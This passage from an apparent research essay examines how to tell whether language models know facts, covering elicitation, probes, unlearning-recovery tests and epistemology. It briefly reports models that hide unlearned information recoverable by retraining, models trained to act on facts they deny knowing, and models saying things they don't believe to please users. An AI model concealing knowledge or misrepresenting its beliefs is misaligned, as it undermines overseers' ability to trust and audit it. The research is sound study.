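If the first letter only narrowed a search, it should help more when fewer words begin with it. Xia and colleagues divided the English failures into three groups by how many words shared the first letter. The typical number was 916 in the lowest group and 2,766 in the highest, so the letter gave about 1.6 bits more information in the lowest group. The models recovered 65% of the words in the lowest group and 56% in the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against a search, because the words that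 fit a particular definition may not be spread across the alphabet in the same way as the whole vocabulary.

A first letter would reveal much more about the Oasis answer. Identifying one of fifty equally likely clubs takes only 5.6 bits. If just two of the clubs start with B, a model that knows the clubs' names but nothing about Oasis will be right half the time when given the letter. The evaluator can check for this by giving the same cue in questions about bands that started elsewhere. If the model answers "the Boardwalk" just as often for those bands, its success with Oasis came from the letter.

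Cues may also work less well for facts than for words. Xia and colleagues tried the same method on 300 capitals, chemical elements and multiplication problems. Among the answers that models could recognise but hadn't produced, a correct cue recovered 2.0% and a wrong one 1.3%. They attribute the difference between facts and words to the fact that a model can work out a product from the question, but not the form of a word. That doesn't explain the result for capitals or elements, so a letter may not be enough to help a model recall a fact about a band.

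### Guesses, associations and inferences

A model can also answer correctly without recalling the fact, even when the prompt gives no hint. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have recalled her birthplace or guessed it from her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a method for separating recall from guesses and surface associations.

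They counted an answer as a guess if it was among the model's top three predictions for only one wording of the question, and as confident if it was in the top three for at least five wordings. To find surface associations, they asked about made-up people. There were no facts about these people to remember, so a confident answer had to come from something else, such as the sound of the name.

They counted an answer as recall only if it was correct and confident and showed no sign of the shortcuts they had looked for. The person or thing in question also had to be popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorised the fact. Popularity is an indirect measure of memorisation, since a model may remember something obscure or miss something famous.

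Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, recalls information. The model had answered all of them correctly. But 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts. Some of these answers may still have been recall, because a model can know where Lindgren was born even if it could have made a good guess from her name alone.

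An evaluator can also check for the model that outputs "the Boardwalk" for every Manchester band by inventing a band and asking where it played its first gig.

Inference is harder to classify. Suppose a model has no record of Oasis's first gig but knows that they rehearsed at the Boardwalk, and concludes that they probably first played there too. This is better than going by a name, because it uses information about Oasis itself. If its reasons were strong enough, we might say that the model knew the answer, as we do with people who work things out, but it still wouldn't have encoded the fact.

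### Prompts fitted to the answers

Early researchers ran into this problem when they tried to improve on hand-written prompts. They had computers use up to 1,000 facts to search for a prompt that worked well for a whole relation, such as country of citizenship, and then tested the prompt on other facts. Some of the resulting prompts were close to gibberish, such as one for citizenship that included the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

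Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, adjusted the vectors that a model receives in place of words. This raised BERT's accuracy to 48.6%, from 31.1% with hand-written prompts. It looked as though BERT knew many more facts than previously thought.

The search and the test used different facts to prevent cheating, but the search facts could still give clues to the test answers because both sets followed the same patterns. Learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't tell you where John Donne was born. However, 60% of the answers about people's native languages were "French", and product names often included the company's name, as with BMW. A simple program trained only on the search facts, without a language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right.

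Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated the search on a network with BERT's design but random weights. Their method still found prompts that produced some correct answers. Because this network had never learned anything, the information must have come from the facts used to choose the prompts.

They then divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if at least one of several models without BERT's training could predict it from the search facts, and hard if none of them could. Their prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is better evidence that the prompts helped BERT recall what it had learned, although Zhong and colleagues couldn't rule out that it came from subtler patterns in the search facts. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still described it as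 unclear whether optimised prompts add knowledge to the model being tested.

### Retraining as a test

An evaluator can also retrain a model briefly to see whether a missing fact comes back, but retraining on the fact itself may just teach the model that fact. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, where they studied whether methods meant to make a model forget certain facts remove those facts or only hide them.

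They retrained the model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others. They chose facts that reveal very little about each other, so the retraining shouldn't have taught the model the tested ones. For information from the models' original training, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy for every method they tried, so most of that information was still in the weights. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that even training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the earlier performance.

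The test depends on the facts being independent, and Zhong and colleagues' results show how easily that assumption can fail. Deeb and Roger guard against this by requiring that training on the first group of facts not help a model that never learned either group. This requirement serves the same purpose as the network with random weights.

They also define a fact as removed when the weights would be the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has no information about whether the year was 1948 or 1949, then supposing it was 1949 wouldn't let anyone predict any difference in the model's weights. This is a strict standard for removal but a weak one for knowledge, because the weights could depend on a fact without that dependence ever affecting an answer.

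We could use the same design for the reverse question about Oasis. The evaluator would train the model on reverse questions about other bands and clubs, leaving out Oasis and the Boardwalk. If the model then answered "Oasis", and a model without the fact didn't after the same training, the training would have helped the first model use information it already had. If the first model still answered "The Stone Roses", the result would be less clear, because the training might not have been good enough.

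Another approach is to measure how much information the training adds. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure that we can write as

*EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the number of bits needed to give the model the correct answer to example *i* just before training on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new example. An answer takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and two bits if the probability is one quarter. If four examples take 6, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new example, the training has added 11 − 4 = 7 bits of useful information.

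If a small amount of information greatly improves a model's answers to many questions, that suggests the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example can show which kind of answer someone wants without teaching any arithmetic. Their measure also depends on the training method, though, so the model and the data alone don't determine it.

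*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap between a model before and after full fine-tuning. If each weight takes up 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits. A thousand independent facts, each with fifty equally likely answers, would take about 5,600 bits. So if training 100 weights brought out all thousand facts, it couldn't have taught the model all of them. But a single such fact takes only 5.6 bits, so the same argument can't show whether the training taught the model about Oasis or helped it remember.

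### Socrates and the slave boy

In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy who has never studied geometry reaches an answer that he may have been either reminded of or taught. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet, then asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet and then three, but realises that squares with those sides would have areas of sixteen and nine. Socrates then draws a larger figure made of four of the original squares, with a diagonal across each. The boy works out that the square formed by the diagonals has an area of eight. Socrates claims that he has only asked questions and that the boy must therefore have recollected the answer.

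Socrates supplied much of the answer. He suggested the diagonals, and many of his questions needed only a "yes". But the boy did more than repeat what he heard, since he calculated the areas and rejected his own first two answers. He was like the chess player who recognises a winning move only when someone points it out.

It seems most accurate to say that the boy worked out the answer with a lot of help. That is possible in geometry, but he couldn't work out where Oasis played their first gig by reasoning alone, because someone would have to give him information about the band.

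Deeb and Roger's test wouldn't settle the boy's case either. If he could later double a square of a different size without help, that would show he now understood the method, but he might have learned it from the first square. The test works for bands and clubs because knowing where one band started is usually little help in working out where another did.

Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and he doesn't claim that the boy already has knowledge. He says the boy will know the answer as well as anyone if someone asks him the same things many times and in many ways. An evaluator would want at least some of those questions to leave out the diagonals.

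## Knowledge measured inside the model

Researchers who have a language model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, as well as the answer itself. Suppose a model always names the wrong club when someone asks where Oasis first played, but something in its activations distinguishes the Boardwalk, the correct answer, from other clubs. A test that checks only the model's answer would miss this.

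### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. To build one for truth, they run the model on many statements known to be true or false and record the activations for each at one layer, or stage of the computation, often at the last token. They train the probe to give high outputs for true statements and low outputs for false ones, then test it on new statements. The model's weights don't change, and the probe receives only the activations, not the text.

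Most probes use a simple formula:

*score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)*

Here *h₁*, *h₂* and so on are the activations. Training determines the weights *w₁*, *w₂* and the constant *b*, and *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)* converts any total into a score between 0 and 1. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose there are two, and training gives *w₁* = 1.5, *w₂* = −1 and *b* = −0.5. A statement with activations 2 and 1 has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. One with activations 0.5 and 1.5 has a total of −1.25 and a score of 0.22. The probe would class the first as true and the second as false.

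If a probe does well on new statements, the activations contain easily extracted information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use it. For example, once Stalnaker's machine for odd and even numbers has its third component, nothing it does reveals whether the first number was even, yet a probe attached to the component that registers that number would be right every time.

The information may not be about truth, either. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a "not". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly", lowered accuracy on a set of common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other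 negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect some property that coincides with truth only in sentences without a "not".

### Ranking the right answer first

Before Gekhman's research on thinking, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts on which a measure of a model's internals does better than any measure of its outputs. They needed a definition of knowledge that would work for both kinds of measure, and they chose one based on ranking. A model knows the answer to a question *q* to the extent that it scores right answers above wrong ones:

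*K_q = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)*

Each pair contains a correct answer *a* and a plausible incorrect answer *ã*, and *S* is a method that uses the model to score answers.

For example, suppose a model usually gives the wrong answer when asked where Oasis played their first gig. In this table, the outside score is the probability that the model produces each answer, and the inside score comes from a probe:

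| Answer | Outside score | Inside score |
|---|---|---|
| The Haçienda | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The Free Trade Hall | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The Boardwalk | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| The Apollo | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Band on the Wall | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Pairing the right answer, the Boardwalk, with each of the four wrong ones gives four pairs. The outside score ranks the Boardwalk above the Apollo and Band on the Wall but below the other two, so two of the four pairs are in the right order and *K_q* = 0.5. The inside score ranks the Boardwalk above all four, so *K_q* = 1.0.

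Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. Two used the probability of producing the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of an affirmative reply. Their internal score came from a probe applied to the model's activations for the question and answer together.

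The researchers asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all small and released in 2023 or 2024. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had a fourth model mark them. If the expected answer never came up, they added it to the list by hand.

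The probe beat every external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external score, as in a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to check a proposed answer, so the models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

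On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The most surprising result is that on about one in six of these questions (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. This is unlikely to be luck, since with 50 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first only about 2% of the time.

This knowledge is hard to use. When the models took the most probable token at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing, but that requires already knowing the answer.

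### How much of it is hidden

A model's degree of knowledge is defined as the average of *K_q* over every paraphrase of a question, and knowledge is perfect only if every pair is in the right order under every paraphrase. But Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, because sampling and marking so many answers already took a lot of computation. "Never produced" therefore means never in 1,000 replies to one prompt. Kim and colleagues found that other wordings often bring out a missing answer, and Calderon and colleagues' tests of encoding suggest that the right context might do the same.

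The paraphrases also test each fact in only one direction. For example, the product is given and the company is the answer, never the reverse. By this definition, a model could count as knowing perfectly where Oasis started and still be unable to name the famous band that started at the Boardwalk.

Unlike the external scores, the probe was also trained on labelled answers. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They chose only questions that the model could already answer, so that the probe would learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. They also removed questions that overlapped with the test. But labelled answers can still reveal patterns, as they can when prompts are fitted to known facts. For example, the probe might learn that a big record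 label is likely to be the right answer. The gap also appeared on the questions about marriage, where such patterns are a less plausible explanation because two people rarely have the same spouse.

In one of their examples, the probe could have used another shortcut. They asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, possibly because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so all eight pairs were in the right order. But ranking names that contain a word from the question above the rest would have ordered these pairs equally well.

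The probe gave its highest-scoring answer, "Volvo Buses", only 0.465, which rates it as slightly more likely to be wrong than right. *K* measures only the order of the answers, and an answer can come first even if nothing in the model marks it as true.

*LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on internal knowledge for rarely checking what a model's training data contained. That check would be useful here because, if the data never mentioned a particular bus or marriage, a good ranking would have to come from inference or a shortcut.

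In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from the premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time.

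A probe trained on problems with other logical structures nevertheless scored 0.96. This score is the chance that the probe rates a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5. But the strength of the model's preference for "yes" over "no", which anyone can calculate from its output probabilities, scored 0.89. The model always preferred "yes", but usually more strongly when the conclusion was valid.

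Suppose this preference is typically 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. A model that says "yes" to anything above 0 will say "yes" to everything, but a cut-off of 5 would separate the two groups. Villuri and colleagues chose a cut-off using some of the problems and tested it on others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped about as much, mostly by shifting the model's preferences towards the middle. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was only 0.008.

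A bad cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and their best external score was already the model's probability of calling an answer correct. If a model classifies too many answers as correct, moving the cut-off changes which answers it accepts but not how it ranks them. Logic problems that supply the premises also differ from questions that require a model to recall facts about a marriage or a record label.

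The controls that Villuri and colleagues used are worth copying. When they removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, evidently because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. A similar test could show how well a probe ranks names when the question about the bus or the marriage is removed. In another experiment, models wrote the conclusions themselves, and ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did. But the probe scored just 0.58 on maze problems that were too long for Qwen3-0.6B to follow, so probes don't find knowledge everywhere.

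Other recent results are mixed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about three percentage points over predictions from the prompt. It suggests that this is because whether an answer is correct depends partly on the world, while something in the activations must determine whether a model refuses a question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in a model's reasoning also added little across questions after adjusting for difficulty. They could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which is the comparison Gekhman and colleagues made.

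### Right answers among the most probable tokens

A simpler measure produces much larger estimates of what models know without saying. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. They count how often the right answer is among the *k* most probable tokens:

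*Hits@k = (number of questions with a match in the top k tokens) / (number of questions)*

On questions from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% with *k* = 1 and 57.9% with *k* = 5.

*Inside-Out* treats token probabilities as external, so by its definition this isn't hidden knowledge. The measure is also very loose, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. "Cardiff" would match "Boardwalk", since both contain "ard". With *k* = 100, the small model Qwen2-1.5B scored 75.3% on questions about the most popular DBpedia entries, but it answered only 1.2% of them correctly.

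Tao and colleagues also prevented models from replying "unsure". On the popular questions, this raised the share of correct answers from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B. These gains are better evidence of knowledge than the top-*k* scores because the models had to produce the answers. They also suggest that the models had been withholding much less knowledge than those scores imply.

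### When an internal state is a belief

Even an accurate probe may be reading something other than what the model itself believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs
- coherence: it is logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning
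- uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects
- use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

The probes that failed on negated sentences show that accuracy on one set of statements isn't enough, and neither is coherence. In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's knowledge without labels by requiring that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can meet this condition. Their experiments indicated that such methods find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent. For example, suppose a prompt describes an Oasis fan with an opinion on everything. The fan accepts exactly one of each statement and its negation, so a probe could be perfectly consistent by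 tracking the fan's opinions, including the mistaken ones.

To check coherence, an evaluator also has to decide which sentences express the same proposition. Herrmann and Levinstein want a model to have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", because both express the same state of affairs. By this standard, a probe should give the same reading for the direct and reverse sentences about Oasis, and a difference would count against calling the representation a belief. But someone who thinks the two sentences express different propositions could accept different readings as coherent.

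The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that one direction in the activations separated true from false affirmative statements about cities, while a different direction did so for negative statements. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions. One tracks truth in general, and the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily confuse the two, which would help explain why the early probes failed.

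Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by altering them and checking whether the output changes in the right way. Chalmers describes an experiment on a network that plays the board game Othello. A probe could read from the network's activations which squares held black or white tiles. When the researchers changed the activations for a black tile on one square to those for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. The right change in output is harder to specify when researchers alter a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help with both honesty and deception, so the right change depends on the model's goal.

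The use criterion is especially hard for hidden knowledge to meet, because a model that never produces the answer a probe ranks first doesn't seem to be using the information, at least for that question. The model could still believe the answer, since the criterion requires only that it tend to use the representation, and it might do so for other questions. Gekhman and colleagues' probes can't settle whether it does, because they show only that activations correlate with correct answers.

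Causal tracing, by contrast, looks for the activations that affect the output. Chalmers explains how Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to look inside GPT-J for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded its activations as it answered "Paris". Then they ran it again but corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer gave this answer. Finally, they restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from the activations just before the output, the most important were in a middle layer.

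The researchers edited this layer to make the model place the tower in Rome, and the edit worked when a sentence started with the tower but not when it started with the city. This result is less surprising given that causal tracing follows one answer to one prompt. Tracing the direct question about Oasis would show which activations matter when the model starts from the band, but we would have to trace the reverse question separately.

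### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify beliefs from internal readings without also studying how a model behaves in many situations. One of their reasons is that a model might accept a claim without believing it. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, as a lawyer might accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Acceptance can affect behaviour, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so a probe's readings for acceptance may closely resemble those for belief.

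Beliefs respond to evidence, while what someone accepts can also depend on what is at stake. An evaluator could therefore test for the difference by raising the stakes without giving the model new evidence about the gig, for example by telling it that a publisher is about to print its answer about Oasis in a guidebook. If the model then stops treating the Boardwalk as the answer, that suggests it had only accepted the claim.

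Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can detect the kind of fragmented beliefs that Elga and Rayo describe, where different situations bring out different information. Still, a probe's reading can depend on the situation. In Tran's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the reading changed with the answer the model stuck to in a conversation. An access table could record such readings alongside the model's answers, but the evaluator would have to take a new reading for each condition.

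They draw a comparison with research on fish that navigate using electric fields. Scientists had been testing the fish with signals that covered the whole body. After observing how the fish caught prey, they realised prey produced much narrower signals. When they tried those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good argument against relying on a probe under one kind of prompt, as Gekhman and colleagues did. It is a weaker argument for putting behaviour first, because researchers can run probes under many conditions too, and behaviour can also give conflicting evidence. For example, researchers have trained models that act on a fact they deny knowing.

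Suppose two models both answer "the Haçienda" in all 1,000 replies to the direct question, but a probe ranks the Boardwalk first in only one of them. If that model has the fact, it should behave differently from the other under some condition. It might name the Boardwalk when given the start of an article about the gig, or after brief training on questions about other bands. If the evaluator tries many conditions and the two models still behave alike, the probe has more likely picked up something else, such as a pattern in the names of clubs.

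## Whether there is one right verdict

Evaluators can agree about every reply a model gives and still disagree about whether it knows a fact. Suppose they have tested the invented model thoroughly and drawn up this access table, with the share of correct replies under each condition:

| Elicitation condition | Usual reply | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Has to continue an article that stops just before the club's name | the Boardwalk | 100% |
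| Gets the band, has to name the club | the Boardwalk | 95% |
| Gets the club, has to name the band | The Stone Roses | 5% |
| Gets the full sentence about Oasis, has to say whether it is true | yes | 100% |

A user, a developer and an auditor each ask whether the model knows where Oasis played their first gig. The user is about to rely on the model's next answer. The developer can pay for either more training data or better recall. The auditor has to report whether the information is in the model at all.

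### Three people and one table

The user only needs the row for their own question. A fan who asks where Oasis started will get the right club 95% of the time, and whether that is good enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L*, checking costs *c*, and the model is right with probability *g*. Relying on the answer without checking is cheaper on average when

*(1 − g)L < c*, or equivalently *g > 1 − c/L*

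If the fan would waste 30 minutes at the wrong club and could check online in two minutes, the threshold is 1 − 2/30, or about 93%, so the fan can go without checking. A publisher who could check for £5 but would have to spend £500 correcting a wrong guidebook needs 99% and should check. Someone writing about Manchester's clubs who starts from the Boardwalk and needs the name of a band will get the right answer only 5% of the time.

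The developer needs to know why the model fails. Calderon and colleagues' pair of rules suits this purpose because it separates facts a model doesn't encode from facts it encodes but can't recall. This model encodes the Oasis fact but fails the reverse question, so adding more articles about the gig would probably waste money. The developer would have to repeat the test on thousands of facts before deciding whether to add data or improve recall. If models store the two directions separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments suggest, these options may overlap, because the way to improve recall may be to add training text with questions whose answer is the band.

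A real auditor would more likely ask about something like a musician's home address, which a company has promised to remove from its model. The auditor should then apply the "some" rule to as many conditions as they can practically test, leaving out any prompt that supplies the answer. Failures count for much less than successes, because someone else may find a prompt that works. By this rule, the Oasis fact is in the model.

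These rules aren't interchangeable. An auditor who counted the model as knowing the address only if it answered every ordinary question correctly could certify that the address was gone, even though the model would still complete an article with it. A developer who accepted one correct answer as knowledge would overlook the model's failures on other questions.

The three verdicts are compatible when each is stated in full. The model usually names the right club when given the band, it can't reliably name the band when given the club, and the information is in its weights. The verdicts seem to conflict only if all three people state them using the word "knows".

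### Whether "knows" changes its meaning

People who disagree about whether a model "knows" a fact may all be right. Contextualists hold that a sentence about what someone knows can mean different things in different conversations, much as "he's tall" does depending on whether the speaker is comparing a boy with his classmates or with adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) describes the usual version, in which the standard for "knows" rises when the speaker has more at stake or when someone raises a serious possibility of error. Invariantists deny that the speaker's situation affects the standard.

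The philosopher Stewart Cohen gives the example of Smith, who reads on his itinerary that his flight stops in Chicago and says he knows it does. Mary and John, who have an important meeting there, point out that the itinerary could contain a misprint and agree that Smith doesn't really know. Contextualists can say that all three are right. If only Mary and John are right, many everyday claims to knowledge are false. If only Smith is right, Mary and John ought to say that he knows but that they still need to check, which Cohen finds hard to make sense of.

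In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) states contextualism precisely. Someone knows *p* if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which *p* is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Here "we" means the people discussing what someone knows, so the verdict can change without any change in the knower. Lewis also gives rules for what we may ignore. We may never ignore what is actually the case, so nobody knows anything false. When a mistake would be disastrous, we may ignore very little. Once someone draws our attention to a possibility, we are no longer ignoring it.

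For Lewis, evidence consists of experience and memory, so a model's weights and prompt would have to take their place. Suppose that every article in the training data took the Boardwalk story from a single interview. If the musician had misremembered, the model would have ended up with the same weights, so its evidence doesn't eliminate that possibility. A fan can properly ignore it and truly say that the model knows where Oasis started. A historian investigating the interview can't ignore it, and can truly say that the model doesn't know. Contextualism is a theory about the word "knows", so the model itself doesn't change when the historian joins the conversation.

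This doesn't explain why the fan and the person writing about clubs give different verdicts. Lewis's possibilities are ways the world might be, and we don't need to imagine Oasis starting somewhere else to notice that the model can't name the band when given the club. For divided minds, Lewis holds that knowing something in one compartment is enough for knowing it, which implies that the model knows the fact whoever is asking.

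That principle also causes trouble for his own theory. Lewis imagines two philosophers on a walk, discussing far-fetched ways they might be wrong about everything. On his theory, they should no longer know where they are, but Lewis says they still do, because the part of the mind that navigates isn't attending to the discussion. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* objects that knowledge is then no longer elusive, since people can keep it while attending to the possibilities that should have destroyed it.

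A contextualist could go further than Lewis and let a speaker's purposes decide which questions count. But invariantists have a simpler explanation. The auditor has found that the model contains some information, the writer has found that it is no use for this job, and neither has to say anything about knowledge. On this view "knows" has one meaning, and an evaluator who calls a single odd success knowledge may be misapplying the word. Contextualists also have to accept that competent speakers often misunderstand a very common word. If a user and an auditor argue about whether a model knows something, they will think they disagree, but on the contextualist's account they may mean different things by "knows".

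Cohen's argument also seems weaker for language models than for passengers. "It knows this, but check before you print it" sounds like normal advice about a chatbot, although people may use "knows" loosely when they talk about software. The everyday cases support contextualism fairly well when the stakes differ, but much less well when the questions differ.

Contextualism doesn't let people choose whatever standard they like, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Contextualism*, Keith DeRose applies it only where speakers reasonably differ in their standards, most plausibly because they have different practical concerns. A company that chose a lenient standard to advertise a higher score wouldn't qualify.

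Lewis thought that saying who knows what was only a "handy but humble approximation" to a full account of which possibilities someone's evidence eliminates. We need the approximation because the full account is hard to give. Evaluators of language models need it less, since they can publish the conditions they tested and the results.

### One true table or several useful ones

Somebody still has to choose the rows of the table, and Elga and Rayo mention two ways to understand that choice. On a realist reading, there is an objective fact about which table represents a particular mind. We might find that table by looking for the one that best combines a close fit to the mind's behaviour with a systematic description. On a modelling reading, a table is a tool that theorists judge by how fruitful it is, and they don't need to say which table a mind "really" has.

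Suppose one evaluator separates direct questions from reverse ones, while another separates questions that ask for a club from questions that ask for a band. Their tables give the same predictions about Oasis, where the direct question asks for the club. But if the training text about another band mentions the club first, the direct question asks for the band, and the predictions differ. Realists and modellers can agree that the table with the correct prediction is better.

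The realist and the modeller disagree when testing doesn't produce a clear winner. Suppose a four-row table predicts 90% of a language model's replies and a 30-row table predicts 93%. A realist has to say that at most one is correct. A modeller can recommend the short table to a developer deciding what kind of training to pay for, and the long one to a user with a particular question. The modeller's reading seems better here, because it is hard to see what fact about the language model could determine how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description.

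Even if there were only one correct table, it wouldn't settle whether a model knows a fact, because we would still have to decide how many of its rows must contain the right information.

### The best interpretation of the behaviour

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended interpretivism, also called interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system doesn't need any particular kind of internal state.

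Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), judge such explanations by whether their predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of situations and are easy to work out. Saying that an apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground is a bad explanation, since we have no independent way to tell what an apple wants. Saying that someone bought coffee because they wanted some is a good explanation, since it is much easier to use than atomic physics and leads to other predictions, such as that they won't want more after several cups.

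Language models may meet this standard too. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may add that Lu reads French and holds office hours. A full explanation would involve the training data and an enormous number of weights. It is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor and has some general beliefs about professors. Attributing beliefs can work even when the model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

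Lederman and Mahowald also argue that models' use of new names is some evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions. Some people think language models are more like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written without believing any of it. That could explain how a model's use of "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, because the name comes from texts about him. But a model that has to invent a new name for Robespierre in a story may call him "Marion Starlight", and it can't have copied that link because nobody had made it before. If the model has intentions, we can explain the link as we would for a human author. Lederman and Mahowald don't think beliefs, desires and intentions require consciousness, and point out that on many philosophical views even spiders and fish have them.

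Interpretivists can tolerate some inconsistency. People make slips of the tongue, and we don't explain those by what they believe. A model that gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything would have no beliefs, but the hypothesis that the invented model believes Oasis started at the Boardwalk fits three of the four rows in its table. Its failures on the reverse question could count as slips, though failing 19 times out of 20 needs its own explanation.

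Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They argue that language models represent the world, but consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slightly different prompt makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as different ways of pursuing one goal. Agents that plan, write and debug software over many steps are evidence for stable goals. But users set those goals, the agents Goldstein and Levinstein discuss keep no memory between sessions, and training may have given them only habits that depend on the prompt.

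They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. They leave the question open and call for more research into how stable models are when prompts change.

Neither reply helps much with the Oasis example. If separate agents answer the direct and reverse questions, one may know the fact and the other may not, but we still can't say whether the model knows it. And a desire to please the user doesn't obviously explain why a model would say "The Stone Roses" if it could have said "Oasis".

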